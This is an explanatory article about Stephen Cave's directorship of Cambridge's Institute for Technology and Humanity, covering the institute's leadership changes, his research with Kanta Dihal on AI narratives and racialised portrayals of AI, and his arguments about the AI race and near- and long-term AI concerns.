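# Stephen Cave as director of the Cambridge Institute for Technology and Humanity

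## How did Stephen Cave come to lead the institute, and who runs it now?

The Institute for Technology and Humanity (ITH) is a research and teaching institute at the University of Cambridge. Its members study how new technologies, especially artificial intelligence (AI), change societies and the environment. It opened on 21 November 2023, bringing together three existing research centres: the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) and the Centre for Human-Inspired AI (CHIA). Stephen Cave, a philosopher and former British diplomat, was its first director. He now runs it jointly with Anna Korhonen, a professor of natural language processing. He is also academic director of CFI, which he has helped to run since 2016.

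Cave took his doctorate in philosophy at Cambridge and then spent nearly a decade in the Foreign Office as a policy adviser and diplomat, according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's profile *Stephen Cave*. He worked there on international treaty negotiations, according to *Dr Stephen Cave*, a profile by Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy. He then went back to writing and academic life. His book *Immortality* (2012) was a *New Scientist* book of the year, and he wrote on philosophy and science for the *Financial Times*, the *Guardian* and the *New York Times*. He returned to the subject of immortality in *Should You Choose to Live Forever?* (2023), a debate with the American philosopher John Martin Fischer in which Cave argues against living forever. The books on AI that he co-edited, beginning with *AI Narratives* (2020), all came after he joined CFI.

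### The founding of CFI

CFI grew out of CSER. In December 2015 the Leverhulme Trust, a British research funder, granted Cambridge £10 million over ten years for a new centre on AI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then CSER's executive director, had worked on the proposal and set out the plan in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge* (2015). Huw Price, the Bertrand Russell Professor of Philosophy and a co-founder of CSER, would direct the centre, with the machine-learning researcher Zoubin Ghahramani as his deputy. The centre would have "spokes" at three other universities, led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom at Oxford, Murray Shanahan at Imperial College London, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell at the University of California, Berkeley. About ten postdoctoral posts would follow.

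The new centre would be separate from CSER but work closely with it. CSER's researchers studied AI as one possible source of catastrophe. Long-term AI safety would also be central to CFI, but Ó hÉigeartaigh gave it a broader remit that included both nearer-term problems, such as lethal autonomous weapons, and philosophical questions about different kinds of intelligence.

His first hiring priority was an executive director, a post he expected to be very influential. The university announced Cave's appointment on 4 July 2016 in a staff notice, *Award winning writer will oversee Artificial Intelligence research collaboration* (University of Cambridge, 2016). CFI opened that October with Price as academic director and Cave as executive director, as The Long + Short's *'Every aspect of our lives will be transformed'* reported. Outsiders almost immediately shortened Cave's title to director, as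 Space Daily did in *Stephen Hawking opens British artificial intelligence hub*.

Cave's job was largely to organise other people's research. By 2021–22 he was overseeing a team of researchers across five programmes, according to Loughborough University's *Dr Stephen Cave*, while also holding a research post in the philosophy faculty. Cambridge advertised the executive directorship again in October 2025. Jobijoba's copy of the advertisement, *Research professor and executive director*, lists the duties as fundraising, conferences, outside partnerships, the teaching programmes and day-to-day management. This list is only a rough guide to what Cave took on in 2016, because CFI had far more teaching to run nine years later.

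At the time, Cave emphasized getting disciplines to cooperate, for which his years of treaty talks had given him some preparation. He told the interviewer in Armstrong (2017), in *AI*, that the question of AI's impact belonged to no single field, and that CFI had to bring the people who build algorithms together with social scientists, philosophers and legal scholars. "But the first step is learning how to talk to each other," he said.

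The partnership has since shrunk. When the University of Cambridge advertised for a research assistant at CFI in mid-2024, it no longer listed Oxford as a partner, only Imperial and Berkeley.

### Three centres, one institute

By 2023 Cambridge had three centres working on related questions. CSER, founded in 2012, studies risks that could cause human extinction or the collapse of civilisation, including engineered pandemics, climate change, super-volcanoes and AI. CFI studies the nature, ethics and impact of AI. CHIA, which Korhonen has directed since 2022, is the technical one of the three. Its members build AI systems in areas such as language, vision and robotics, and try to design them around the people who will use them. At the time of the launch, one of its doctoral students was working on algorithms that let people with severe motor disabilities type with their eyes.

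The university brought the three centres "under one banner", as it put it in its launch announcement, *Ensuring technology benefits humanity*. In its own launch notice, the Institute for Technology and Humanity offered the centres a home and an "umbrella structure" while they continued their existing work, so calling this a merger would overstate the change. Staff at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk described their centre as one of the institute's founders in *Institute for Technology and Humanity launches in Cambridge* (2023), and did not suggest that it had dissolved.

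The centres mostly share practical arrangements. They share administrators and an address in Mill Lane, in central Cambridge, and the institute runs postgraduate programmes under its own name. Rachel Burgess, listed as Institute Manager in May 2026, also oversaw research management, finances and personnel for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, according to that centre's *Rachel Burgess* profile.

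The centres have kept their names and their directors, and most academics on the institute's staff list have a centre's initials after their job title. More importantly, the duties of CFI's executive director include fundraising. *Director (Fixed term)* (2024), an advertisement by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) for a new head, also lists fundraising, along with leading efforts to "secure longevity for the Centre within the University". CSER is therefore still responsible for securing its own future, and the director of ITH probably has less control over research at CSER or CHIA than the title implies.

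ITH belongs to the School of Arts and Humanities, one of the six schools into which Cambridge groups its faculties and departments. According to the University of Cambridge's *Humanising Our Digital Futures*, the three centres are University Research Centres and together make up the institute. Roboticists are unusual in an arts school, though their presence is less surprising given that Korhonen's own chair is in the faculty of languages and linguistics.

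The best public figure for the institute's size is its annual expenditure of about £6 million, given in the University of Cambridge's *Institute Manager* (2026), a job advertisement dated 29 June. The figure covers the whole institute, with no breakdown by centre. The manager would oversee this spending, work with the co-directors and report to the school's Deputy Secretary. In May 2026 the institute listed 53 people, 27 of them academic staff.

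The Leverhulme grant averages £1 million a year. It was also originally due to run out at about this time, since it was to last ten years and CFI's tenth anniversary is in October 2026. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote in 2015 that the founders would try to add longer-lasting funding to it.

### Changes of leadership since 2023

Cave remained at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) when he took charge of the larger ITH. CFI's *Stephen Cave* profile lists him as director of both bodies, and the mid-2024 advertisement lists him as CFI's academic director, the title Price held when the centre opened. The launch announcement for ITH includes interviews with the directors of CHIA and CSER, but its CFI interview is with an associate director, Dorian Peters, presumably because Cave already appeared in the article as head of the institute.

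The table compares the leadership at the launch with the leadership in *People*, the Institute for Technology and Humanity's staff list as of May 2026.

| Body | November 2023 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ITH | Stephen Cave, director | Stephen Cave and Anna Korhonen, co-directors |
| CFI | Stephen Cave | Stephen Cave, academic director; Rachel Adams, executive director |
| CHIA | Anna Korhonen, director | Anna Korhonen, director; Ramit Debnath, executive director |
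| CSER | Matthew Connelly, director | S. M. Amadae, director |

The start of the co-directorship is harder to date than the other changes. At the launch, Korhonen's only title in the institute was her post at CHIA. *Anna Korhonen*, her CV at the European academy of scholars Academia Europaea, lists her as the institute's co-director since 2024. If that is right, Cave was sole director for little more than a year at most.

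Neither the CV nor the institute's profiles of the two directors give a reason for the change. The Centre for Human-Inspired Artificial Intelligence's *Anna Korhonen* profile describes her as the institute's co-founder as well as its co-director. Joint leadership may have recognised her part in setting up the institute, but this is a guess.

Many biographies of Cave are out of date and call him the institute's only director, although he had probably given up sole charge by the end of 2024. United Agents, his literary agency, still listed him that way in *Stephen Cave* in July 2026, and CFI's own profile of him has the same mistake.

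In October 2025 the University of Cambridge advertised for a research professor who would also serve as CFI's executive director while Cave was co-director of ITH. The advertisement, *Research Professor and Executive Director (Part Time, Temporary Cover) Internal Secondment Opportunity*, was for a post of three days a week for one year from 1 January 2026, open only to people already working at the university. Korhonen's CV dates from June 2025 at the latest, so the joint directorship of ITH was already in place when the university advertised the CFI post.

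The post went to Rachel Adams, the founder and chief executive of the Global Centre on AI Governance, a research group that works on fairer ways of using and regulating AI. The Institute for Technology and Humanity announced her appointment in an undated notice, and she was on the staff list by May 2026. CFI again had separate academic and executive directors, as in 2016. Cave now held Price's old title of academic director, and Adams held Cave's old title of executive director.

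Cave does not appear to have left CFI, but how far he has stepped back is harder to judge. Adams manages it day to day. However, the university advertised her post as temporary cover until the end of 2026, with the executive director working closely with ITH's co-directors, one of whom is Cave. He was also the contact for questions about the job.

CHIA has a similar arrangement. Ramit Debnath, who works on AI for climate and sustainability, became its executive director to strengthen the centre's leadership, according to the University of Cambridge. Each of ITH's co-directors therefore still heads a centre and shares the work there with an executive director.

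CSER has had the least settled leadership of the three. Matthew Connelly, a historian from Columbia University in New York, became its director in July 2023, four months before the institute opened. A grant from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, had allowed CSER to offer its next director five years, according to the non-profit's *University of Cambridge* grant summary. Connelly stayed about a year and a half. Columbia offered him the post of vice dean for AI initiatives, and by November 2024 CSER was looking for a successor.

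The successor's post was for only one year at first, far short of five, and could be full-time or part-time. CSER would use that year to make the case for a permanent directorship, a case that depended on the success of a new master's degree. S. M. Amadae came from the University of Helsinki in March 2025, according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Sonja Amadae* profile. She is a political scientist who works on nuclear war and on how AI affects people's ability to govern catastrophic risks. She was still director in June 2026, three months after that first year ended.

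## What did Cave's research on stories about AI find?

While running CFI, Cave also did research, much of it with Kanta Dihal, a researcher at the centre. They studied AI narratives, the recurring stories and images in fiction, the press or policy about what intelligent machines are and will do. They found that English-language stories repeat the same few hopes and fears, that most of these hopes and fears worried the British public, and that the machines in the stories are usually portrayed as white. They also argued that such stories affect how engineers build AI, how governments regulate it and how the public receives it. They had little direct evidence for this, and later experiments support only part of it.

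### Why stories might matter

The work began as a joint project of CFI and the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences. Between May 2017 and May 2018, it brought more than 150 people, including AI researchers, literary scholars, journalists and politicians, to four workshops in Cambridge and London. Cave, Dihal and five co-authors wrote up the discussions in the Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018).

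Cave and his colleagues concluded that popular English-language portrayals of AI usually give it a human body and are either extremely hopeful or extremely fearful. Some of the reasons are practical. Films need actors, so screen robots tend to look like people. Stories also need conflict, which a perfect world lacks. Studios prefer to finance films that resemble earlier successes, and the *Terminator* series, which began in 1984, was about to get its sixth film.

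Cave and his co-authors thought this could do harm in several ways. People with inflated hopes may lose confidence in the whole field when the technology falls short. Exaggerated fears can stop people from using helpful systems, or draw attention to humanoid robots and away from biased decisions and lost privacy. Politicians may then regulate the wrong things because they or their voters believe the stories. Cave had a similar worry about talk of an AI race between nations.

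The evidence came mostly from older technologies. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, promised nuclear power "too cheap to meter", and critics were still quoting him decades later. Opposition to genetically modified crops drew on wider worries about corporate power. Some participants thought fear had helped make the nuclear industry take safety seriously. These were the recollections of people who had taken part in the debates, and the Royal Society report called for more research on the effects of AI narratives.

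Dihal pointed out in the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL* that a 100-page US Navy report refers to Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which Asimov invented as a storytelling device. The reference shows that fiction had reached a military policy document, but not whether it changed any decision.

### Four hopes and four fears

For *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, Cave and Dihal (2019) surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction. They sorted what they found into four pairs, each a hope with a matching fear:

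- **Immortality and inhumanity.** AI could help people to live much longer, but they might lose their identity and become more machine than human.
- **Ease and obsolescence.** AI could free people from work, but it might also make them redundant.
- **Gratification and alienation.** AI could satisfy people's desires, including for company, until they no longer need each other.
- **Dominance and uprising.** AI could give its owners power over others, and then turn on its owners.

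Control links each hope to its fear. E. M. Forster's short story "The Machine Stops" (1909) illustrates this for the second pair. People live underground in separate rooms, where a vast machine supplies food, air and conversation. They have no work to do, and they eventually come to worship the machine. When it breaks down, nobody knows how to repair it, and they die. The machine's purpose never changes, but people become less able to do anything for themselves as it does more for them.

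In a lecture for the University of Cambridge Institute of Continuing Education, Dihal explained that the hopes are unstable because a machine able to fulfil them would need humanlike qualities, which would also let it refuse. This explains the fear of an uprising well, but the fear of obsolescence less well, since Forster's machine never refuses to do anything.

### What the British public thought

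Cave and Dihal next tried the eight stories on the public, working with Kate Coughlan of the BBC. *Scary Robots* (2019) reports their online survey of 1,078 people, weighted to represent the UK population. The 85% who had heard of AI read eight one-sentence scenarios in random order, without the labels, and rated each from 1 (concerned) to 10 (excited). The table counts scores of 1 to 3 as concern and 8 to 10 as excitement. The likelihood column comes from a similar scale.

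| Story | Scenario, shortened | Had heard it | Excited | Concerned | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immortality | AI transforms medicine so that we could live forever | 19% | 25% | 21% | 19% |
| Inhumanity | AI enhances our bodies until we are more machine than human | 13% | 8% | 38% | 12% |
| Ease | Computers do more everyday tasks for us | 53% | 29% | 13% | 48% |
| Obsolescence | We rely too much on machines, which replace people in jobs and relationships | 55% | 8% | 51% | 35% |
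| Gratification | AI becomes the perfect friend | 16% | 11% | 30% | 18% |
| Alienation | We prefer AI's company to that of people | 20% | 8% | 51% | 18% |
| Dominance | Smarter weapons strengthen our military | 30% | 17% | 34% | 42% |
| Uprising | Computers become more powerful than us | 44% | 7% | 45% | 30% |

Only ease and immortality excited more people than they worried. The other two supposed hopes, a perfect friend and a stronger military, worried more people than they excited. Cave and colleagues took this as support for pairing each hope with a fear, since respondents seemed to notice the fear behind the hope. That is plausible for the friend, but smarter weapons probably alarm people for simpler reasons.

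The wording also makes the scores for ease and immortality hard to compare, because ease describes a small change and immortality an enormous one. The obsolescence scenario mentions relationships as well as jobs, which the researchers admitted was an oversight, so its 51% does not measure the fear of unemployment alone.

The survey also asked people to describe AI to a friend. Of the 622 who did so, 42% gave a plausible definition and 25% mentioned robots. Of all respondents, 62% felt unable to influence how AI would develop, often because they thought companies and governments would not listen to them. These results predate ChatGPT and are best read as a record of British opinion in the late 2010s.

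The survey cannot show whether the stories caused the worry, and some of its results fit that idea poorly. Only 14 respondents brought up fiction, most often the film *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*. Respondents' sense of powerlessness was unrelated to which stories they had heard. To the researchers' surprise, people with lower incomes and less education were less likely to know the uprising story (39% against 47%), although British tabloids often illustrate AI news with pictures of the Terminator.

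### Race and the idea of intelligence

In *The Whiteness of AI* (2020), Cave and Dihal argued that the English-speaking West mostly portrays intelligent machines as white, in colour, ethnicity or both. They drew on humanoid robots, voice assistants, stock images, and film and television. For the images, they ran two Google searches in April 2020 through an anonymous browser, so that their search histories would not affect the results. Most of the humanlike figures were white. So were the actors who played the Terminator, the replicants of *Blade Runner* and Ava in *Ex Machina*, and the actor who voiced HAL, the bodiless computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

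People see race in robots. Cave and Dihal cite an experiment in which Christoph Bartneck and colleagues coloured pictures of the same robot to match different human skin tones. Between 53% and 70% of participants assigned the robot the matching race, while 7% to 20% answered that race did not apply. Players of a simple shooting game also showed a bias against black robots similar to that against black people.

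The simplest explanation for why AI is portrayed as white is that the people portraying it are mostly white and treat whiteness as the default. Cave and Dihal thought this was insufficient, because the same industries have often given aliens non-white features. Ming the Merciless, the villain of *Flash Gordon*, for example, is an East Asian stereotype. They proposed two further explanations. One is that Western culture has long treated intelligence, professional work and power as white attributes, so a machine with them also looks white. The other is a fantasy of leisure in which white machines replace the people of colour who now do much of the domestic work.

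The comparison with aliens is the strongest part of the argument because it gives a reason to look beyond the default. The leisure fantasy explanation is harder to check because it depends on interpreting advertisements and utopian fiction. Cave and Dihal called their methods qualitative and wrote that all three explanations needed further investigation.

Cave and Dihal also expected images of white machines to cause harm. Such images could influence who applies for jobs in AI and who gets them, and could focus public concern on white-collar professionals when marginalised groups are likely to suffer more. Cave and Dihal speculated that officials might trust a machine they think of as white over a person who is not white.

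In *More than Skin Deep* (2021), the philosopher Shelley Park accepted the main finding but wanted a more complicated account. She noted that designers often model their products on idealised wives and secretaries rather than on themselves. Some white machines on screen are childlike or failing, so they hardly symbolise superior intelligence. More diverse casting does not necessarily help either, since the villain Darth Vader has a Black actor's voice.

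In their reply, *Race and AI* (2021), Cave and Dihal agreed with Park and refined their claim to say that white machines can play any part, while non-white machines get only stereotyped ones. In *Ex Machina*, the white android talks her way to freedom, the East Asian one is a silent servant and the Black one has no head. This version of the claim is more precise but harder to refute, since a white genius and a white thug both fit it. A counterexample would have to be a powerful, intelligent machine that is not white. Cave and Dihal gave one themselves, the android soldier played by Anthony Mackie in *Outside the Wire* (2021), to show how film-makers could break the pattern.

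Cave and Dihal also discussed a dilemma raised by the philosopher Robert Sparrow. Many robots are servants, so making them look Black or Asian could repeat old racist ideas about who should serve. Sparrow proposed avoiding giving robots a race, or even a human likeness. Cave and Dihal saw a drawback in this, because in one study users felt closer to a chatbot that shared their racial identity, and the effect was particularly strong for Black participants. They were more hopeful about stories that criticise the stereotypes, as the television series *Westworld* does, or that give powerful roles to non-white machines.

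*The White of the AI* (2021), in the online magazine Quillette, was more hostile. It rejected the link with race and colonialism, arguing that AI is essentially the automation of mathematics and logic. This largely misses the point, because the paper it criticizes is about portrayals of AI, and mathematics does not explain why the robots in stock photographs are white.

In *The Problem with Intelligence* (2020), which he wrote alone, Cave argued that the concept of intelligence carries values from its history, because people have used it to justify patriarchy, colonialism and scientific racism. Colonisers, for example, ranked other peoples as less intelligent and concluded that they were unfit to govern themselves. In a talk reported by the Centre for Science and Policy, Cave traced this way of thinking from the value Plato and Aristotle placed on thought to modern IQ tests.

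He connected this history to the fear of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If intelligence is a single scale, and those higher up are entitled to rule those below, then a machine above us looks like our future master. This may explain why people so readily fear superintelligence, but the fear could still be justified, since a very capable machine could be dangerous whatever people once used the word "intelligence" to defend.

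### The edited books

The Institute for Technology and Humanity lists three co-edited books under Cave's work on AI ethics. The first, *AI Narratives* (2020), traces stories about AI back to antiquity. Its opening chapters cover Homer's intelligent machines, medieval ideas about demons and devices, and the legend that the medieval scholar Albertus Magnus owned an android. Cave and Dihal had already described some of this history in a 2018 *Nature* essay, *The automaton chronicles*, which includes Talos, the bronze giant of Greek myth who throws boulders at invaders.

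*AI Narratives* also includes work by Gabriel Recchia, who used computational methods to study a database of more than 100,000 film subtitles. He found that control and its loss were a recurring theme in films about AI, and presented the analysis at the first Royal Society workshop. This finding supports the four pairs without depending on Cave and Dihal's own reading.

The first phase of the project covered only the English-speaking West, a gap that the Royal Society report acknowledged. The report noted that robots in Japanese fiction are more often friends or tools than slaves. *Imagining AI* (2023) filled this gap by describing how people in many parts of the world picture intelligent machines. *Feminist AI* (2023) is less concerned with stories and applies feminist theory to algorithms and data, as well as to how people imagine AI.

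### Do stories change what people think?

Other research makes it harder to blame public worry on frightening stories. Kelley, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic*, cite an earlier analysis which found that *New York Times* coverage of AI was consistently more optimistic than pessimistic. This is evidence against the idea that press coverage is simply gloomy, although one American newspaper is a poor guide to British tabloids or to film.

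Kelley and colleagues also cite American polls with much more positive results than the British survey. In a 2018 Gallup survey, 76% of respondents expected AI to have a positive effect on their lives. In a 2016 poll, only 19% said they had seen none of several films about AI, such as *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*, so many Americans had evidently seen films in which machines rebel and were still hopeful about AI.

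For *From tools to thieves* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues asked Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like...". They collected 11,790 valid answers between May 2023 and August 2024, from samples that matched the US population. The most common comparisons were with a tool (10%), a brain (10%) and a search engine (9%). Robots, including the Terminator, accounted for 8%.

To measure how human each metaphor made AI seem, they used a language model to compare the likelihood of "he" or "she" with that of "it". For instance, "AI is a teacher" counts as human-like because "he is a teacher" is much likelier than "it is a teacher". By this measure, human-likeness rose 34% over the period. Warmth, which they scored separately, rose 41%, while competence fell 8%.

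The metaphors also helped predict trust. Age, gender, race and frequency of AI use explained 12% of the variation in how much people trusted AI. Adding the metaphors and their scores raised this to 21%. People who called AI a thief trusted it less, and those who called it a god or a brain trusted it more. However, Cheng and colleagues warn that their data cannot show cause and effect. Someone who already distrusts AI may be more likely to call it a thief.

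In an experiment reported in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 815 Americans before and after they read seven or eight pages about AI. Most read neutral explanations of either recommendation systems or large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Half of the versions of these explanations used human-like wording, such as saying that models "think", and half avoided it. The researchers compared how opinions changed on 13 measures, including responsibility for harm, loss of control and the replacement of workers.

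The wording made almost no difference. In the combined results for the two technologies, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other.

A separate group of 97 people, who read articles warning of catastrophic risks from AI, did become more negative about AI's effect on society (extremely strong evidence) and less confident that testing could make it safe (strong evidence). The articles had no clear effect on whether people expected humans to lose control of AI, though one might expect them to increase that fear most.

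The result on social impact is more reliable because the question was the same before and after reading. The questions about safety testing changed between the two surveys, and everyone answered them in the same order, so some of the shift in those answers may come from the questions. Hou and colleagues also measured opinion only immediately after reading. Most people encounter stories about AI repeatedly over years, which could have a larger or different effect.

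This partly supports Cave's argument. The Royal Society project counted non-fiction as narrative, and a few pages of non-fiction changed opinions in this experiment, at least briefly. The experiment did not test novels, films or pictures of white robots. It also did not cover engineers and governments, where the claim would matter most. In *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, Rehak (2025) still assumes that narratives influence design and regulation, without testing this. The case for that influence rests largely on historical comparisons and on examples like the Navy's reference to Asimov.

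## What did Cave argue about AI risk, and what did he say the institute was for?

Cave has treated AI risk largely as a problem of cooperation. In two papers with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of CSER, he warned against treating AI development as a race and argued that researchers who study AI's present harms and those who study its future dangers should pay more attention to each other. At the launch of ITH in November 2023, he argued more broadly that new technologies can destabilise whole societies and that preventing this takes many disciplines. He based this argument on history, which gives good reason for caution but little guidance on what to do.

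### The AI race

The race between nations is the story about AI with the clearest connection to policy. In 2017 China's State Council published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would rule the world. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) considered the risks of talking about AI as a race and of an actual race. They thought both could encourage people to neglect safety and governance, and could make conflict more likely. The paper shared the best paper award at a 2018 conference on AI, ethics and society.

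An actual race is dangerous because a company that spends six months testing a system may lose its lead to a rival that does not, so each company tests less than it would if the others also waited. Rosa, Afanasjeva and Millership, who wrote up a workshop on the subject for the AI company GoodAI, also worried that most people might never share in the benefits of AI developed in a race. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh both attended the workshop.

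Talk of an AI race can do damage even if no race is under way. A government that believes its rival is rushing ahead may hurry too, and so start a race. Companies can also use the story to resist regulation. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in Transformer, gives an example from 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate that restricting American work in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind China. The example shows that at least one powerful executive found the argument useful, but not that it changed any senator's mind.

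Hagendorff (2019) cited the race paper in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, a review of 21 sets of guidelines, and put the point more strongly. He thought that a race, real or imagined, makes safety precautions and dialogue between research groups less likely because people come to see their competitors as enemies. He drew on general work about how groups treat outsiders, not on studies of AI laboratories.

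Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh also discussed how AI researchers could respond, and briefly explored other ways of describing AI development that would encourage collaboration and responsible progress. Hagendorff's alternative description was global cooperation on safe and beneficial AI. A new description could help where rivalry rests on a misunderstanding, but governments with real reasons to distrust each other would also need agreements that each side could check.

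Not all competition is harmful. In *AGI*, a set of slides about artificial general intelligence (AI able to do most of what people can), Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019) pointed out that AI involves many competitions, including those for researchers and for new markets, and that competition can drive innovation. He listed military uses and the concentration of power separately.

It is still unclear how real the race is. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) lists signs that there was no race to AGI in mid-2025. Governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced AI, researchers still moved between countries and leading laboratories, and developers let anyone download many of the best models. The paper also cites a later finding by Ó hÉigeartaigh that neither China's public rhetoric nor the available evidence on its investment showed it was racing to build AGI.

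The American government's AI Action Plan nonetheless compares AI with the space race and calls on the United States and its allies to win the AI race. In May 2026, Arbel and Tokson objected in Lawfare, a website on law and national security, that AI has no finish line comparable to the Moon landing. New weapons have usually spread quickly to other countries able to build them, so a lead in AI might not last either.

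*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept at least a 10% risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind a rival, which is a more alarming version of Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's worry about safety. The rhetoric of an AI race has persisted, but critics continue to challenge it. In June 2026, Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy published an anthology that challenges the idea of AI as a contest with one winner.

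### Near-term and long-term concerns

Researchers who study AI's effects were themselves divided between those who worked on near-term concerns, such as privacy and biased algorithms, and those who worked on long-term concerns, such as AI with broad superhuman abilities. Some in the long-term group thought the dangers they studied mattered far more than anything else, while some in the near-term group called those fears a distraction from real problems. Hagendorff, for example, wrote in 2019 that "real" experts generally found the idea of strong AI "rather absurd", a judgement that now looks mistaken.

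CSER reported that the new journal *Nature Machine Intelligence* had invited Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh to contribute a paper. In the two-page *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), they wrote that it is a mistake to see near-term and long-term concerns as disconnected. They argued that people worried about the long term should pay attention to present-day research directions, policies and collaborations, because these could affect what happens later.

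A technique for explaining why a program refused someone a loan might one day help engineers inspect a much more capable system. A treaty on autonomous weapons would give governments practice negotiating limits on AI. Companies and academics who have worked together on privacy may find it easier to cooperate in an emergency.

In return, people working on present harms could use the other group's forecasts and contingency planning. For instance, a city deciding whether to allow facial recognition at one railway station might decide differently after considering what would happen if every camera had it.

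The argument about policy is probably the strongest, since laws and institutions often outlast the technology that prompted them. The connection through research is less certain because a method that works on today's systems may fail on very different ones. These connections don't settle how to divide limited money and attention, since someone could accept them all and still think a grant would do more good if spent on biased algorithms than on superintelligence.

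In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone objected to the distinction between "near-term" and "long-term". Prunkl was a philosopher at Oxford, and Whittlestone worked at CFI, Cave's own centre. They found that people use the two terms to mean several things at once, and they separated four questions, each with a range of possible answers.

| Dimension | Typical "near-term" focus | Typical "long-term" focus |
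|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Today's AI systems | Much more advanced systems |
| Impacts | Immediate effects on society | Effects far into the future |
| Certainty | Well-understood problems | Speculative problems |
| Extremity | Harms of any size | Very large harms |

Many problems do not fit neatly into either the near-term or the long-term category. A biased algorithm already in use, for example, could entrench inequality for generations. Prunkl and Whittlestone feared that researchers would neglect such cases, along with the effects of AI over the next five to ten years.

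They cited the bridging paper as one example of muddled definitions. Its definitions mix timing with certainty, since Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh described near-term issues as both immediate and having "fairly clear players and parameters", and long-term issues as "less certain".

Such confusion can lead people to argue about the wrong question. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued against Nick Bostrom's warnings about superintelligence by citing a survey in which experts did not expect it soon, but Bostrom's argument did not depend on the timing. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought the two men really disagreed about how important and feasible it was to work on the problem now.

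They traced other disagreements to values, such as whether to put people alive today before future generations, and to factual questions, such as how fast AI will improve. They asked researchers to state these assumptions openly and to say whether "long-term" referred to the technology or its effects.

This objection applies more to Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's vocabulary than to their conclusion. If many problems lie between the two camps, the camps have even more reason to work together. But the image of a bridge fits less well, because a bridge connects two separate sides.

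A more practical proposal was to cooperate without settling the deeper disagreement. *Bridging the gap*, which Matthijs Maas co-wrote and finished revising while at CSER, borrows the legal idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same decision for different reasons. Both camps might, for example, want companies to let outsiders test their systems before release, one to look for discrimination and the other for dangerous abilities. The proposal covers only selected policies where the camps' interests overlap, and it would be little help in deciding what the outsiders should test first.

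Sætra (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, found that people in AI ethics and regulation still struggled to consider both kinds of risk together, and warned that society might end up managing neither.

### The case for the institute

At ITH's launch, Cave extended his argument from AI to technology in general, which he called a "double-edged sword". He said that nuclear energy could help solve the climate crisis but also threatened to obliterate humanity, and that social media had connected people around the world but contributed to disinformation and even genocide. He had found similar hopes and fears in stories about AI, but he rejected the fatalism of many of those stories. He told BBC News in *Cambridge University launches Institute for Technology and Humanity* that neither triumph nor disaster was inevitable.

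His main precedent was the industrial revolution. Earlier waves of technology had brought higher incomes, longer lives and a larger population, but had also caused huge harm. He said the industrial revolution had fuelled communism, fascism, colonial expansion and the greenhouse gases that now threaten the biosphere.

He therefore warned against complacency. He thought people had become used to very fast technological change, but that those in a country like Britain found it hard to imagine losing their political system or their relative peace and prosperity. He argued that history showed technology could provoke revolution, civil war or the collapse of democracy, and that people had to take these possibilities seriously to avoid them.

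The historical argument is stronger for greenhouse gases, which are directly linked to industrialisation because industry ran on coal, than for the political costs. Communists took power in Russia and China while both were still largely agricultural, whereas Britain, the first country to industrialise, kept its parliament. European states had been building overseas empires for centuries before the steam engine, although steamships and modern guns helped them to conquer more. Cave said only that industrialisation "fuelled" these developments, which is easier to defend than the claim that it caused them.

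A bigger difficulty is that about 150 years passed between Britain's first water-powered cotton mills and Mussolini's government, and nobody in the 1770s could have planned for fascism. The example shows that a major technology can have political effects its inventors never foresaw. That is a good reason not to be complacent, but it gives little help in planning against particular disasters. Cave also stressed that change is now faster and larger in scale than before. If so, the danger may be greater than in the past, but past examples are also less useful for predicting it.

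History therefore supports caution, and is also a good reason to study politics and society alongside the technology, and so to have an institute that employs historians as well as engineers. It cannot show how likely a catastrophe is, or whether governments should slow AI down, regulate particular uses or prepare for its effects.

Cave praised the EU's AI Act, then still under negotiation, and Britain's AI safety summit earlier that month, but said such initiatives needed proper research behind them. He argued that lawmakers had to understand how AI might work in five or ten years, or they would risk "regulating redundant technology". He presented this as a job for the institute, along with thinking about worst cases in advance.

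Cave's five to ten years match the period that Prunkl and Whittlestone thought researchers were neglecting. But forecasting AI that far ahead is very difficult, and a law based on a wrong forecast could become outdated just as quickly as one based on no forecast. It would be safer to use research on AI's likely development to help decide which rules officials should be able to revise quickly.

Cave gave philosophy, his own discipline, a special role. He said it could bring the institute's historians, AI engineers and experts on social structures together to discuss which directions were better and more ethical. This is reasonable in that engineers and historians often need help to see that they are using a word like "intelligence" or "risk" differently, as the argument over "long-term" shows. But he did not explain why philosophers would do this better than, say, historians of science, and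 clearer terms do not resolve conflicts of interest between companies, governments and the public.

### What the other directors wanted

Anna Korhonen's aims for the institute were closer to engineering. She thought developers built too much AI without its users in mind, and that AI should adapt to people's needs. For example, ChatGPT and similar systems mainly served speakers of major languages such as English and Chinese, and her colleagues at CHIA were looking for ways to extend AI to at least the next thousand languages.

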